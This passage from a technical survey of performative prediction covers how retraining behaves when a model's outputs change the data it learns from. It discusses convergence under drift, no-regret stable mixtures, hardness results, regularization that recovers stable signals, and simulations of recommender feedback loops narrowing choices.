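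When b = −1.5, the factor is 1 − 2.5η, and the predictions settle on average for any η below 0.8, so a small enough step prevents lasting oscillation. When b = 1.2, the factor is 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds 1 for every positive step, so a smaller step slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that gradient descent can fail at every step size once ε reaches c/β. In one dimension, this failure occurs only when the gain b is positive. The sensitivity ε equals |b|, so it has the same value whether the population reinforces the prediction or overcorrects.

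This distinction may explain a result that Drusvyatskiy and Xiao left unexplained. In their simulation of people gaming a classifier, retraining oscillated widely. The proximal point method, which refits the model with a penalty for moving far from the current one, converged at five settings of the penalty and oscillated only at the weakest. Their theory gives both methods the same cutoff for convergence. If negative feedback caused the oscillations, the penalty would have damped them, as a small step does.

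With several parameters, a population can have both kinds of feedback. In a two-parameter example from the same paper, the mean outcome for each parameter is ρ times the other parameter. At ρ = 1.25, the gain is 1.25 when both parameters rise together and −1.25 when they move in opposite directions. Small steps damp the movement in opposite directions, but the joint movement still grows.

Lazy deployment can undo the damping. In a constructed example with b = −1.5 and η = 0.1, the learner takes a fixed number of steps between deployments. The average prediction converges with up to 15 steps. With 16 or more, the learner gets so close to the best fit on the old data that it overshoots, as retraining does, and the swings grow.

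### Learning before the population has settled

The analysis of greedy deployment so far assumes that the population reacts fully before the next example arrives. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) let each example depend on the previous one as well as on the model, so the examples form a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on the model. In their main case, a random group of loan applicants notices the current model each round, and these applicants change their features by one step towards whatever would serve them best. The bank then requests data from one applicant drawn from the whole population and updates the model as in greedy deployment.

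The guarantee requires ρ below 1 and two further conditions on the chain. The chain must settle quickly enough into the distribution D(θ) when the bank keeps its model fixed, and a small change in the model must change the transition probabilities only slightly. Li and Wai also assume a limit on how far the slope on any single example can differ from the average. With steps shrinking as 1/k, the expected squared distance to the stable model again falls as 1/k. The chain's mixing time, roughly how long its starting state continues to affect it, changes only the constant.

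Each slope is biased because applicants are still reacting to earlier models. The bank could remove the bias by waiting for them to finish, but Li and Wai show that it doesn't need to. As the steps shrink, the model changes more and more slowly, so the population can catch up and the bias fades.

Learning can still take longer when the population reacts slowly. In the one-dimensional model with b = −1.5 and η = 0.1, the error shrinks on average by a quarter each round if the population reacts at once. If only a tenth of the response happens per round, the error eventually shrinks by about a tenth each round. Li and Wai's credit simulation also converged slightly more slowly when applicants adapted more slowly. Their simulation of a single noisy number showed the opposite, because outcomes that kept part of their previous value also fluctuated less.

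To reach the optimal model when the population reacts gradually, the learner must know how its model will move the data, in addition to following these slopes. Ray and colleagues deal with the gradual reaction by having the learner wait until the population has mostly responded. They assume geometric decay, meaning that the unfinished part of the response shrinks by the same factor every round, so the waiting time needs to grow only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. According to Brown and colleagues, the method can use batches of slopes or batches of losses alone, and has finite-sample guarantees that hold with high probability in both cases.

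Izzo and colleagues update the model without waiting for the population to settle. They assume that the population's distribution has a known form with unknown parameters, such as a normal distribution whose mean moves. Their learner uses recent deployments to estimate how these parameters depend on the model and on their own previous values, then calculates the long-run effect of changing the model. They too prove convergence and bound the number of samples needed. Estimation errors matter most when the population has a long memory, because calculating the long-run effect involves dividing by 1 minus the carry-over. If the true carry-over is 0.9 and the learner estimates 0.92, it overstates the long-run effect by a quarter.

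### Following a target that drifts

Shrinking steps make sense only if the stable model doesn't move. A recession or a new competitor can move it, and a learner whose steps have become tiny can't keep up. With a constant step, the learner stays responsive but also keeps reacting to noise.

The one-dimensional model shows the trade-off exactly. As a constructed example, let b = 0.5, let a rise by 0.01 every round, and let each round bring one outcome with noise variance 1. The stable prediction, a/(1−b), then rises by 0.02 per round. Each step closes a fraction η(1−b), or 0.5η, of the gap between the learner's average prediction and the stable one. The gap stops growing when the correction equals the drift, at 0.5η × lag = 0.02, so

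lag = 0.04/η

The noise adds random error around this lag. Each step multiplies the existing variance V by (1 − η(1−b))² and adds η² of new variance. V therefore levels off where V = (1 − η(1−b))²V + η², which gives

V = η / ((1−b)(2 − η(1−b)))

The mean squared distance from the stable prediction is the lag squared plus V.

| Step size η | Lag | Lag squared | Noise variance V | Mean squared error |
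|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The best step size η is close to 0.15. At η = 0.05, most of the learner's error comes from lagging behind the population, while at η = 0.5 most of it comes from sampling noise. The last row shows the result of retraining on only the newest outcome.

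Positive feedback makes drift harder to follow. A gain of 0.5 doubles the speed of the stable prediction and halves the rate at which the learner corrects its error, so the lag is four times the 0.01/η it would be without feedback. At η = 0.05 the prediction lags by 0.8, but outcomes exceed predictions by only 0.4 on average, because the low prediction also lowers the outcomes. An analyst who ignored the feedback would underestimate the necessary correction by half.

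Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, proved the general version. Let Δ bound the typical movement of the stable model per round, let σ² bound the variance of the slopes, and write m for c − εβ. With a constant and sufficiently small step, the expected squared distance to the current stable model is at most a constant multiple of

(a starting error that dies out) + ησ²/m + (Δ/(mη))²

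The last two terms are the noise and the squared lag. The step that minimizes their sum is (2Δ²/(mσ²))^(1/3), unless smoothness requires a smaller one. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best step and the remaining squared error both grow fourfold. For the example above, the formula gives η of about 0.12 and the exact optimum is about 0.144, but using the formula's step only raises the error from 0.23 to 0.24.

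A learner that starts far from the target can begin with a larger step size η and repeatedly move it halfway towards its best constant value. Cutler and colleagues show that this reaches the same error level sooner than using that value from the start. They also prove bounds that hold with high probability in a single run. A lender needs such bounds because it cannot repeat a recession and average the results. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) mentions similar work by Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese, who analysed how well projected gradient descent tracks a target that moves both with time and with the learner's decisions. Projected gradient descent returns the parameters to an allowed range after every step.

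### When only part of the data reacts

All these results require the feedback to be weak enough. *Partially Performative Prediction* shows how an outside source of data can relax this condition. In round t, a share 1 − α of the data comes from D(θ), which depends on the model, and the remaining α comes from a distribution Pₜ that changes for reasons unrelated to the model. The share α may also vary over time.

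In the one-dimensional model, this mixture reduces the gain from b to (1−α)b. With b = 1.2, retraining diverges if everyone reacts to the model. If a quarter of the data comes from people who ignore it, the gain falls to 0.9 and retraining converges. A fixed group of unresponsive people can therefore prevent divergence when no choice of step size could. In general, the condition εβ/c < 1 relaxes to (1−α)εβ/c < 1, where α is the smallest share of the data that comes from such people at any time.

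The outside data can also move the target, so the paper measures the learner against the stable model of each round. Stability regret is the sum, over T rounds, of the learner's performative risk minus the risk of that round's stable model. For retraining, it is at most a constant times

initial distance to the stable model + path length

where the path length is the total distance that the stable model travels. (Regret bounds against a fixed model have a different use, in proving that mixtures of models are stable.)

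If the outside distribution never changes and α is constant, the path length is zero and total regret stays bounded as T grows. If α fades as 1/√t while the outside distribution keeps making bounded jumps, total regret grows no faster than √T, so average regret per round still goes to zero, provided the feedback is weak enough without the outside data. Under steady drift, the path length grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer guarantees that average regret goes to zero. This is consistent with the permanent lag in the worked example.

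Full-gradient descent has the same kind of bound, and so does lazy deployment if it collects enough examples per round. The bound for greedy deployment is much weaker, guaranteeing a vanishing average only if the movements of the stable model shrink faster than 1/t. The paper leaves open whether a better proof could give greedy deployment a bound as strong as the others, but its version of greedy deployment uses steps that shrink as 1/t, and in the drifting example the lag of 0.04/η would keep growing as the step size η fell.

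A simulation on credit card records of 30,000 people shows both effects of the outside data. The researchers assumed a formula for how people change their features and added an outside group that doesn't react to the model. When that group changed at random every round, retraining had less regret if the group's share of the data faded quickly. When the group stayed the same, regret was lower if its share faded slowly, and lowest if all the data came from it. So whether people who ignore the model make learning easier depends on whether they change for other reasons.

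The paper also measures learners against the optimal model of each round. One algorithm deploys two slightly different models, for example to two halves of the population, and uses the difference in their losses to estimate which way to adjust the model. Both losses reflect the population's reaction, so the learner descends the performative risk. If that risk is convex in every round and the model has d parameters, the regret is at most proportional to d√T × (1 + path length of the optimal models). A version that deploys one model per round and sees one example has a weaker bound, with √d × T^(3/4) in place of d√T.

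A large share of outside data makes convexity easier to achieve, because the loss on those data doesn't depend on how anyone responds. The two-model comparison works because the population in this framework reacts at once. If borrowers needed several rounds to adjust, the measured difference would include only the first part of their response, and the algorithm could move in the wrong direction.

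## No-regret learning and stability without limits on influence

The convergence results so far require the population to react weakly and smoothly to the model. If it reacts more strongly, retraining can diverge even though a stable model exists, but a better method might still find that model. In the one-dimensional model, for example, retraining with a gain of 1.2 moves away from the stable prediction, but the lender can work out a and b from two deployments (leaving noise aside) and then calculate the stable prediction as a/(1−b).

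This shortcut can fail when there are many parameters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded range. Like the 1954 argument about public forecasts, their proof doesn't give a method for finding one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that once ρ exceeds 1, there is probably no efficient method that always finds a stable model.

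Their result places the problem in a class called PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be very hard. Solving them is like looking for a dead end in a huge network of one-way roads, where every junction has at most one road in and one road out. A traveller who starts at a junction with no road in must eventually reach a dead end, but the route may pass through exponentially many junctions, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

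The hardness holds even with squared loss and outcomes that depend linearly on the model. Anagnostides and colleagues call a model stable to within a tolerance τ if the slope of the loss, measured on the model's own data, implies that moving to any other allowed model would reduce the loss by at most τ. With parameters between 0 and 1, finding such a model is PPAD-hard even if ρ is at most 1 + τ/0.0147. At τ = 0.001, hard cases so occur by ρ = 1.07. Without the limits on the parameters, the stable model would solve a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. With the limits, the learner must also determine which parameters lie at the edge of their range, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

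One of their constructions embeds a hard fixed-point problem in a population whose outcomes mostly repeat the model's prediction. Let T be a function whose fixed point is hard to find, and let the outcome be (1−λ)θ + λT(θ). Under squared loss, retraining moves θ to the outcome, so θ is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. As λ shrinks, the outcome gets closer to the prediction, and the bound on ρ falls towards 1. Every model also gets closer to being stable, so the learner needs a finer tolerance to identify the real fixed point.

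A related result shows that even a learner that could see the exact retrained model for every θ it tried would need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture about PPAD. Efficient algorithms still exist slightly above the old cutoff, up to a ρ of about 1 plus a constant times τ⁴. A lender could also force ρ below 1 by penalizing large parameters more heavily, which raises the curvature c, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

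If the response is discontinuous, a stable model may not exist, as in the threshold example, where the outcome is 1 for predictions up to 1/2 and 0 for higher predictions.

### Mixtures and no-regret algorithms

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution draw a model at random from a mixture for each deployment. The population reacts to the model drawn, and the institution pools the resulting data. The mixture's stability gap is

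(average loss of the deployed models, each on its own data) − (lowest average loss of any single model on the pooled data)

A mixture is stable to within τ if this gap is at most τ. When the mixture always draws the same model, this definition reduces to the original one.

Randomness alone doesn't make a mixture stable. In the threshold example, an equal mixture of 0 and 1 has an average loss of 1. The pooled outcomes are half ones and half zeros, and a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4 on those outcomes, so the gap is 3/4. An equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.51 produces the same pooled outcomes, but its average loss is about 0.255, so the gap is about 0.005.

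No-regret algorithms find good mixtures. They come from online learning, where the learner chooses θ(t) in each round and is then scored by a loss function, which an adversary may pick after seeing that choice. The regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed θ in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if this difference grows more slowly than T for every sequence of losses. This guarantee holds even if an adversary reacts to the learner, so it also holds if a population does.

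Farina and Perdomo's theorem follows from this. A deterministic no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds and receives one example drawn from D(θ(t)) in each round t. If the loss is bounded, the mixture that gives every deployed model equal weight has an expected stability gap of at most Regret(T)/T, whatever the distribution map.

To prove it, fix any comparison model θ′. Let e(t) be the loss of θ(t) minus the loss of θ′ on the example that actually arrived in round t, and let ē(t) be the average of this difference over all of D(θ(t)). The gap relative to θ′ is the average of ē(t) over the rounds. Adding and subtracting e(t) gives

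average of ē(t) = average of (ē(t) − e(t)) + average of e(t)

The first term is sampling error. The algorithm fixes θ(t) before the example arrives, so ē(t) − e(t) has mean zero given everything up to that point. Such differences form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum also has mean zero, even though each round depends on all the earlier ones. The second term compares the learner with θ′ on the examples the learner received, so it is at most Regret(T)/T.

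The earlier proofs needed a limit on sensitivity because they compared the populations that two different models produce. This proof compares two models on the same population in each round, so it holds however far the population moves between rounds.

### How fast the gap closes

Standard regret bounds now become stability bounds. Let G bound the slope of the loss and let W be the width of the allowed range of parameters. For a convex loss, greedy gradient descent with steps of W/(G√t) gives a mixture whose expected gap is at most 1.5GW/√T. If the loss also has strong convexity c, steps of 1/(ct) reduce the bound to

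G²(1 + log T)/(2cT)

Refitting on all past examples in every round, known as follow-the-leader in online learning, has the same bound. For example, if G, W and c all equal 1, 10,000 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.015 in the convex case and about 0.0005 in the strongly convex case.

No such bound holds for retraining as described so far, which fits only the latest data. Including older data keeps the learner from repeatedly adjusting to its most recent effect, as in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues.

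Squared loss and logistic loss without an added penalty fall between the two cases. On a single example, each loss depends on only one combination of the parameters, so it is flat in every other direction and not strongly convex. The online Newton step algorithm still achieves a gap proportional to d log T/T for d parameters. According to Farina and Perdomo, these are the first positive stability results for the two losses without a penalty.

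The fast rates hold on average over many hypothetical runs, but a lender has only one run. For a single run, the theorem's high-probability version adds a sampling term that shrinks only as 1/√T, and it is an open question whether the fast rate holds there as well.

### The threshold example resolved

Under squared loss, retraining on all past data means predicting the average of all past outcomes. In the threshold example, starting from 0, the predictions are

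0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571, …

From the third round on, every odd-numbered prediction is exactly 1/2 and produces a 1, while every even-numbered prediction is above 1/2 by 1/(2(t−1)), where t is the round number, and produces a 0. (The formula printed in the paper puts the deviations below 1/2, which doesn't fit its own rule for ties.) Over the first 100 rounds, the average loss is about 0.275, a gap of about 0.025 from the 0.25 of the best fixed prediction on the same outcomes. With retraining on the latest data alone, the gap would still be 0.75.

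The predictions approach 1/2, which is also the optimal model, so stability and optimality coincide in the limit. But the institution can't deploy 1/2 forever, because every outcome would then be 1. It has to keep alternating or drawing at random between predictions on either side of the cutoff. If a school's extra help decides whether pupils graduate, this mixture works as a lottery for that help. About half the pupils get the help and graduate, so the forecast of 1/2 is right on average.

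### When the data depend on every earlier model

The proof assumes only that the algorithm chose θ(t) before the example in round t arrived. The distribution in that round can therefore depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. Farina and Perdomo call the models θ(1), …, θ(T) a stable sequence if their average loss exceeds that of the best fixed model, scored on the same data, by an amount that shrinks to zero as T grows. Every no-regret algorithm produces a stable sequence, at least in expectation. The argument also extends to several learners who share a population. Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because a policy also affects which situations arise next.

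This theorem, unlike the earlier one on populations with memory, covers towns that stay poor after lending stops, and even populations that never settle. For example, if outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 regardless of which model is deployed, a learner that predicts the average of past outcomes soon stays close to 1/2, and its predictions form a stable sequence.

The conclusion is weaker in exchange. Without memory, an institution can keep drawing models from the stable mixture it has found and the guarantee still holds, but with memory, deploying the same models again or in a different order may produce different data. The stability of a sequence therefore describes only the rounds that have already happened, and does not identify a model or mixture to use next.

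### What a stable system can still get wrong

All these guarantees evaluate the comparison model on data that the deployed models produced, so they don't cover what would have happened if the institution had used the comparison model from the start. Suppose a music service has recommended a narrow range of songs for years. Its listeners now skip 10% of those songs and would skip 30% of a broader selection. If the broader selection is the best alternative on the recorded data, the service's sequence of models is stable. Listeners might skip only 5% if they had received broad recommendations all along, but the comparison cannot include this outcome because it never happened.

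Even without memory, a stable model can be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic gave an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) where the stable model maximizes the performative risk for every ρ between 1/2 and 1, so retraining converges to it. A constructed case of the same kind shows how this happens. A video platform chooses how heavily to promote a new genre, from 0 to 10. Promotion at level θ costs θ²/2 and earns θ times the demand, and demand is 0.75θ because people learn to like what they are shown. The loss, cost minus earnings, is

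θ²/2 − θ × demand

For any fixed level of demand, the best θ equals the demand. Retraining therefore multiplies θ by 0.75 each round and converges to 0. With no promotion there is no demand, so further retraining keeps θ at 0. But the performative risk is −θ²/4, so 0 is the worst choice, and full promotion would earn a net 25.

Adding half the squared demand to this loss turns it into half the squared error, (θ − demand)²/2. The added term doesn't depend on θ once the data are fixed, so retraining behaves exactly as before and 0 is still stable. Under the new loss, however, 0 is optimal. We therefore cannot tell from retraining data whether a stable model is the best or the worst, because this may depend on a term in the loss that doesn't affect the fit.

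Farina and Perdomo present their result as explaining why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. The one-dimensional model suggests a narrower reading. In the runaway case with a = 1, b = 1.2 and no noise, suppose predictions are restricted to between −10 and 10 so that the loss is bounded. Starting from 0, retraining on the latest data reaches 10 in seven rounds. Retraining on all past data takes about 160. At 10, outcomes average 13, and 10 is the best fit the range allows, so the model is stable. It also has the highest performative risk in the range, while −5, which lies in the opposite direction from the starting point, would predict without error. The no-regret guarantee holds throughout, but the prediction stops growing only because its range is limited.

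Finding the optimal model directly can also be computationally hard. Anagnostides and colleagues note that finding the optimal classifier is NP-hard when people respond to it strategically. They prove that even finding a classifier that no single label change would improve is as hard as a class of local search problems with no known fast algorithm. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the distribution map would make stable solutions optimal as well.

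### Reaching a stable mixture with few deployments

The no-regret approach deploys one model per round. With G = W = 1, the convex bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 22,500 deployments. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day yet release only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/τ), again for any distribution map.

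Their algorithm narrows down the set of models that might still beat everything deployed so far:

1. Choose a model near the middle of the remaining region, deploy it and collect a batch of data.
2. Average the slope of the loss over the batch, treating the data as fixed.
3. Discard the uphill side of the region. Since the loss is convex, no model there would have done better on this batch.
4. Repeat until the region is too small to contain a ball of a certain radius.

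At that point, for every comparison model, at least one deployed model produced data on which the comparison model has almost no advantage. A minimax theorem from game theory then implies that the deployed models can be weighted so that no comparison model has more than a small average advantage. The algorithm calculates these weights from the recorded slopes, without further deployments.

With one parameter, the procedure repeatedly halves the range it searches. In the threshold example, it deploys 0.5, gets a 1 and keeps the upper half. It then deploys 0.75, gets a 0 and keeps the range from 0.5 to 0.75. Continuing this way, the eighth deployment is about 0.504. An equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.504 has a gap of about 0.002. Retraining on all past data would need more than 1,600 rounds to reach a gap that small.

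Each deployment needs a batch of about 1/τ² examples for convex losses and about 1/τ for strongly convex losses, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can use far fewer deployments when τ is small compared with 1/d. To prove this, Farina and Perdomo construct populations for which deploying a model gives the learner exactly the information it would get from one query in ordinary convex optimization, where the minimum number of queries is known. It remains open whether the number of examples is also close to the minimum.

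When ρ is at most 1, a single model can replace the mixture. Its parameters are the weighted average of those in the mixture. This requires a slightly stronger form of stability, which the algorithm also achieves if the batches are large enough. The number of deployments doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, and the method works even at ρ = 1. Plain retraining, by contrast, can need nearly 700 rounds at ρ = 0.99 to shrink its error a thousandfold. Averaging fails in the threshold example, where ρ is infinite, because the mean of 0.5 and 0.504 lies above the cutoff, so every outcome would be 0.

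The guarantees require a convex loss. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome always equals the prediction θ and the loss is 1 − (outcome − θ)², so the learner would do better if its prediction were wrong, but it never is. Every mixture then has a gap of at least 1/4. The guarantees therefore don't cover neural networks in general, since their loss is not convex in their parameters. Even with a convex loss, an exactly stable mixture may not exist. In the threshold example, the gap can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

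The fast method also lacks two advantages of no-regret learning. A no-regret algorithm limits the learner's losses, relative to the best fixed model, while it is still learning, whereas the cutting procedure guarantees only the performance of the final mixture. The models it tries along the way may perform badly. The cutting procedure also assumes a population without memory, since a batch from borrowers who have only partly reacted could make the bank discard the wrong side of the region. Farina and Perdomo leave the extension to populations with memory for future work.

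## Strong influence: recovering a real signal or amplifying the model's own output

No-regret methods find stable mixtures however strongly a population reacts, but the models in a stable mixture may not have learned anything real. If a video gets most of its views because a platform promoted it, a model trained on those views may have learned about the video or only about past promotion. Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can recover the real signal even when it is small, if the learner shrinks every fit.

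Take the runaway case of the one-dimensional model, with a = 1 and b = 1.2. If the learner adds a penalty λθ² to the squared loss, the best fit becomes the mean outcome divided by 1 + λ, and retraining becomes

θ(t+1) = (a + bθ(t)) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, each round multiplies the prediction's distance from its fixed point by 0.8 instead of 1.2, and the predictions converge to 3.33. Outcomes then average 5, so the prediction is inaccurate, and it is also far from the stable prediction of −5. But it has the same sign as a, the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence. When the model scores many items, the same property preserves their ranking.

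### What the principle assumes

Hardt assumes that the average outcome for a case with features x is

s(x) + b × (deployed prediction for x)

where s(x) is the stable signal, which no model influences. In his example the outcome is the time a visitor spends watching a video, s(x) reflects the video's quality, and b captures the extra viewing that comes from prominent display. The basic theorem requires a nonzero signal and the same gain b for every x. It also assumes that the population reacts at once and that the learner sees the whole distribution and can fit any function of the features.

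Penalized retraining then multiplies the distance from its limit by b/(1+λ) each round. It converges whenever |b| < 1 + λ, and the limit is

s(x) / (1 + λ − b)

Each prediction is the signal times the same positive constant, so the predictions rank the videos by quality. The institution chooses λ, so it can handle any gain. Regularization here controls feedback, even with unlimited data, whereas it normally keeps a model from overfitting a finite sample.

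This works for arbitrarily strong influence only if strength is measured by the gain b, the influence per unit of prediction. The penalty makes the predictions smaller, so for a positive gain the model ends up causing a share b/(1+λ) of each outcome, which is always less than 1. Each round multiplies the error by that same share, so a signal that contributes little takes many rounds to emerge. In Hardt's closing example, a click depends 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality, so reducing the initial error tenfold takes 22 rounds.

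Deployment is allowed to change the mix of features in any way, whereas the original theory limits every change in the data. The best fit at x depends only on the outcomes at x, so it stays the same even if a new model triples the number of cooking videos people watch. However, every kind of case must remain in the data, and recommenders easily violate this condition.

Hardt also extends the result to some nonlinear responses. Suppose the outcome is a click, and its log-odds equal s(x) plus b times the log-odds that the model predicts. The click probability then follows an S-shaped curve, but retraining with logistic loss still produces the linear update. The result also holds for other one-to-one response curves if the learner knows the curve and builds it into its loss.

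In another extension, the prediction for one item affects the outcomes of others, as when promoting one video takes viewers from the rest. A matrix B (or, in general, a linear operator) replaces b, and penalized retraining converges from every starting point if all eigenvalues of B are smaller than 1 + λ in absolute value. The limit usually no longer points in the direction of s. This convergence doesn't contradict the finding that stable models can be hard to compute, because Hardt's model doesn't constrain the parameters.

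### The right ranking and the wrong numbers

As a constructed illustration, let videos A and B have qualities 3 and 1, so s = (3, 1), and let the gain be 5. With λ = 9, each fit is a tenth of the average outcome:

θ(t+1) = 0.1(s + 5θ(t))

If the platform starts with predictions of (0, 2), which favour the worse video, B, the next four pairs are (0.3, 1.1), (0.45, 0.65), (0.525, 0.425) and (0.563, 0.313). The prediction for video A overtakes the one for B in the third round. The limit is 0.2s, or (0.6, 0.2), and each round halves the distance to it.

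At that limit the outcomes average (6, 2), ten times the predictions. A platform that only sorts videos could use these predictions, but one that sells advertising based on predicted watch time could not. Without the penalty, the stable model is −s/4, or (−0.75, −0.25). These numbers are best read as watch time above or below some norm. This model predicts every outcome correctly but ranks B above A. When the gain exceeds 1, a model without error therefore ranks the videos in the wrong order, and the penalty corrects the order but makes the predictions less accurate.

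Hardt shows that the shortcut of calculating the gain from a few deployments also works for many items at once. In this example, the predictions first change by (0.3, −0.9) and then by (0.15, −0.45). The second change is 0.5 times the first, and this ratio equals b/(1+λ), so b is 5. The update rule then gives s = (3, 1). But if the signal or the gain changes between rounds, the ratio no longer measures b.

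Uneven influence can distort the ranking. Suppose the gain stays at 5 for video A but differs for B, perhaps because B has a striking thumbnail that works well in a prominent position. Each prediction converges to the video's quality divided by the difference between 10 and that video's gain.

| Gain for B | Limit for A | Limit for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | correct ranking and proportions |
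| 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | correct ranking, most of the difference gone |
| 9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | reversed ranking |
| 12 | 0.6 | none | B's prediction grows without limit |

A heavier penalty corrects most of the distortion. If each fit is a hundredth of the outcome instead of a tenth, gains of 5 and 9 lead to predictions of about 0.032 and 0.011, close to the correct ratio of 3 to 1. Such small predictions barely influence the outcomes, so the data consist almost entirely of signal.

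This remedy fails if the platform displays videos in order of predicted watch time, because dividing every prediction by ten leaves the order unchanged. For rankings, Hardt proposes normalization, which rescales the predictions to a fixed length before each deployment. If the gain is positive and equal for all items, the direction of the predictions converges to that of the signal, unless they start in the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the two directions by at most b/(α+b), where b is the gain and α is the length of the signal. In the example, α is about 3.16, so this factor is 0.61 at a gain of 5 and 0.94 at a gain of 50. With unequal gains of 5 and 9, retraining with normalization still reverses the ranking. With a gain of −5, if retraining reaches the correct ranking, it then alternates between that ranking and its reverse.

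Both methods also need a response without jumps. Suppose the top position adds a fixed 5 units of watch time, whatever the predictions are. If B starts on top, it gets 6 units and A gets 3, so every retrained model keeps B on top. If A starts on top, it stays there too. Every dataset contains the real difference in quality between A and B, but retraining never corrects a wrong initial ranking.

### Recommenders and narrowing tastes

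In Hardt's model the population has no memory, so only the model carries old influence forward. A user's tastes can do so as well. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a user whose interest in an item changes every time the recommender shows it. In the simplest version, each showing turns the interest into

(1 + k) × interest + c

The constant c resembles a stable signal, but if k is positive, interest still diverges, as predictions do in the one-dimensional model when the gain exceeds 1. Shrinking the model's fits cannot stop this, because the growth happens in the user. The recommender can only slow it by showing the item less often.

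Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. Their weaker theorem requires only some chance of a rise when interest is high and some chance of a fall when it is low. Meeting this condition does not establish reinforcement. Interest that always drifts back towards an average but receives normally distributed shocks also meets it, because a rare shock eventually exceeds any bound. Their stronger theorem shows that interest goes to one extreme and stays there if its steps are bounded and, at both extremes, it moves away from the centre on average.

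In the simulation, a user saw five of 100 items per step for 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and seeing it without clicking changed that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Except for random selection, every recommender tested soon concentrated on the five items with the strongest reinforcement. A recommender with perfect knowledge of current interests pushed them to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to explore. Adding a little noise to this recommender made the problem worse, because the occasional random choice revealed items with even stronger reinforcement. A steadily growing catalogue stopped the process for the exploring algorithms, but not for the recommender with perfect knowledge.

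The simulation assumes reinforcement and measures its consequences, so it cannot show that real tastes behave this way. The paper's claim that interest in every item runs to an extreme is also too broad, because about half the items had a negative step. A click on one of these items lowered interest in it, which pulls interest back towards zero.

Users' choices can become more alike even if their tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences who each chose one item per step while ten new items arrived. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much more the pair's choices overlapped than they would have under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders were trained only once, the excess overlap was small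 and soon faded. When they were retrained at every step, it kept growing under all of them except random selection, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. The users who lost the most utility also tended to have the most excess overlap.

*T-RECS* (2021) rebuilt this experiment from its published description and ran 400 trials per recommender. The numbers differed somewhat, but repeated training again produced much more homogenization than training once.

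These users' fixed preferences were a stable signal, but retraining still failed to recover it. Their choices violate Hardt's assumptions in two ways. Users choose one item from a ranked list, so a small change in a score can change which item they choose, and the platform learns little about items it ranks low. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the data to account for past recommendations, which increased utility and reduced homogenization.

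Later simulations differ on individual diversity. Using Amazon purchase data, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated overall demand on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which used retail and music data, found that when a fixed share of choices followed recommendations, individual diversity fell over time under every recommender. The results may be compatible, since introducing recommendations could broaden people's choices at first and repeated retraining could then narrow them.

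### What retraining adds in a city and on a video platform

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of retraining by comparing recommenders that retrained every week with copies that trained only once. The simulation covered about three years and used the real GPS schedules of 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago. Recommendations determined where residents ate, subject to travel distance and each venue's capacity.

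At the end of the simulation, 21–71% of food venues had no simulated visitors under weekly retraining, compared with 5–30% under a single training. Retraining caused 55–75% of the loss, depending on the city and the algorithm. Each model trained on the last four months of visits, so a venue with no visits in that period dropped out of the recommendations. Hardt's theorem excludes this case, in which part of the data disappears.

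The main setting also removes the signal, because residents follow a recommendation on every food trip. After the first four months, the training data contain no restaurant choices that people made on their own. Real residents ignore many recommendations, and their own choices would keep some venues in the data. The percentages are therefore more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as forecasts for actual cities.

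Retraining also made residents mix more or less with other income groups, depending on the algorithm. Recommending the places each person already visited most made residents 15–21% more segregated than they really were, and retraining accounted for about three quarters of that increase. Two algorithms that relied more on other people's visits reduced segregation below its real level, and retraining reduced it further. In Boston, ranking less popular venues higher cut the share of unvisited venues by 54–75% while reducing the algorithms' accuracy on past visits by at most 15%.

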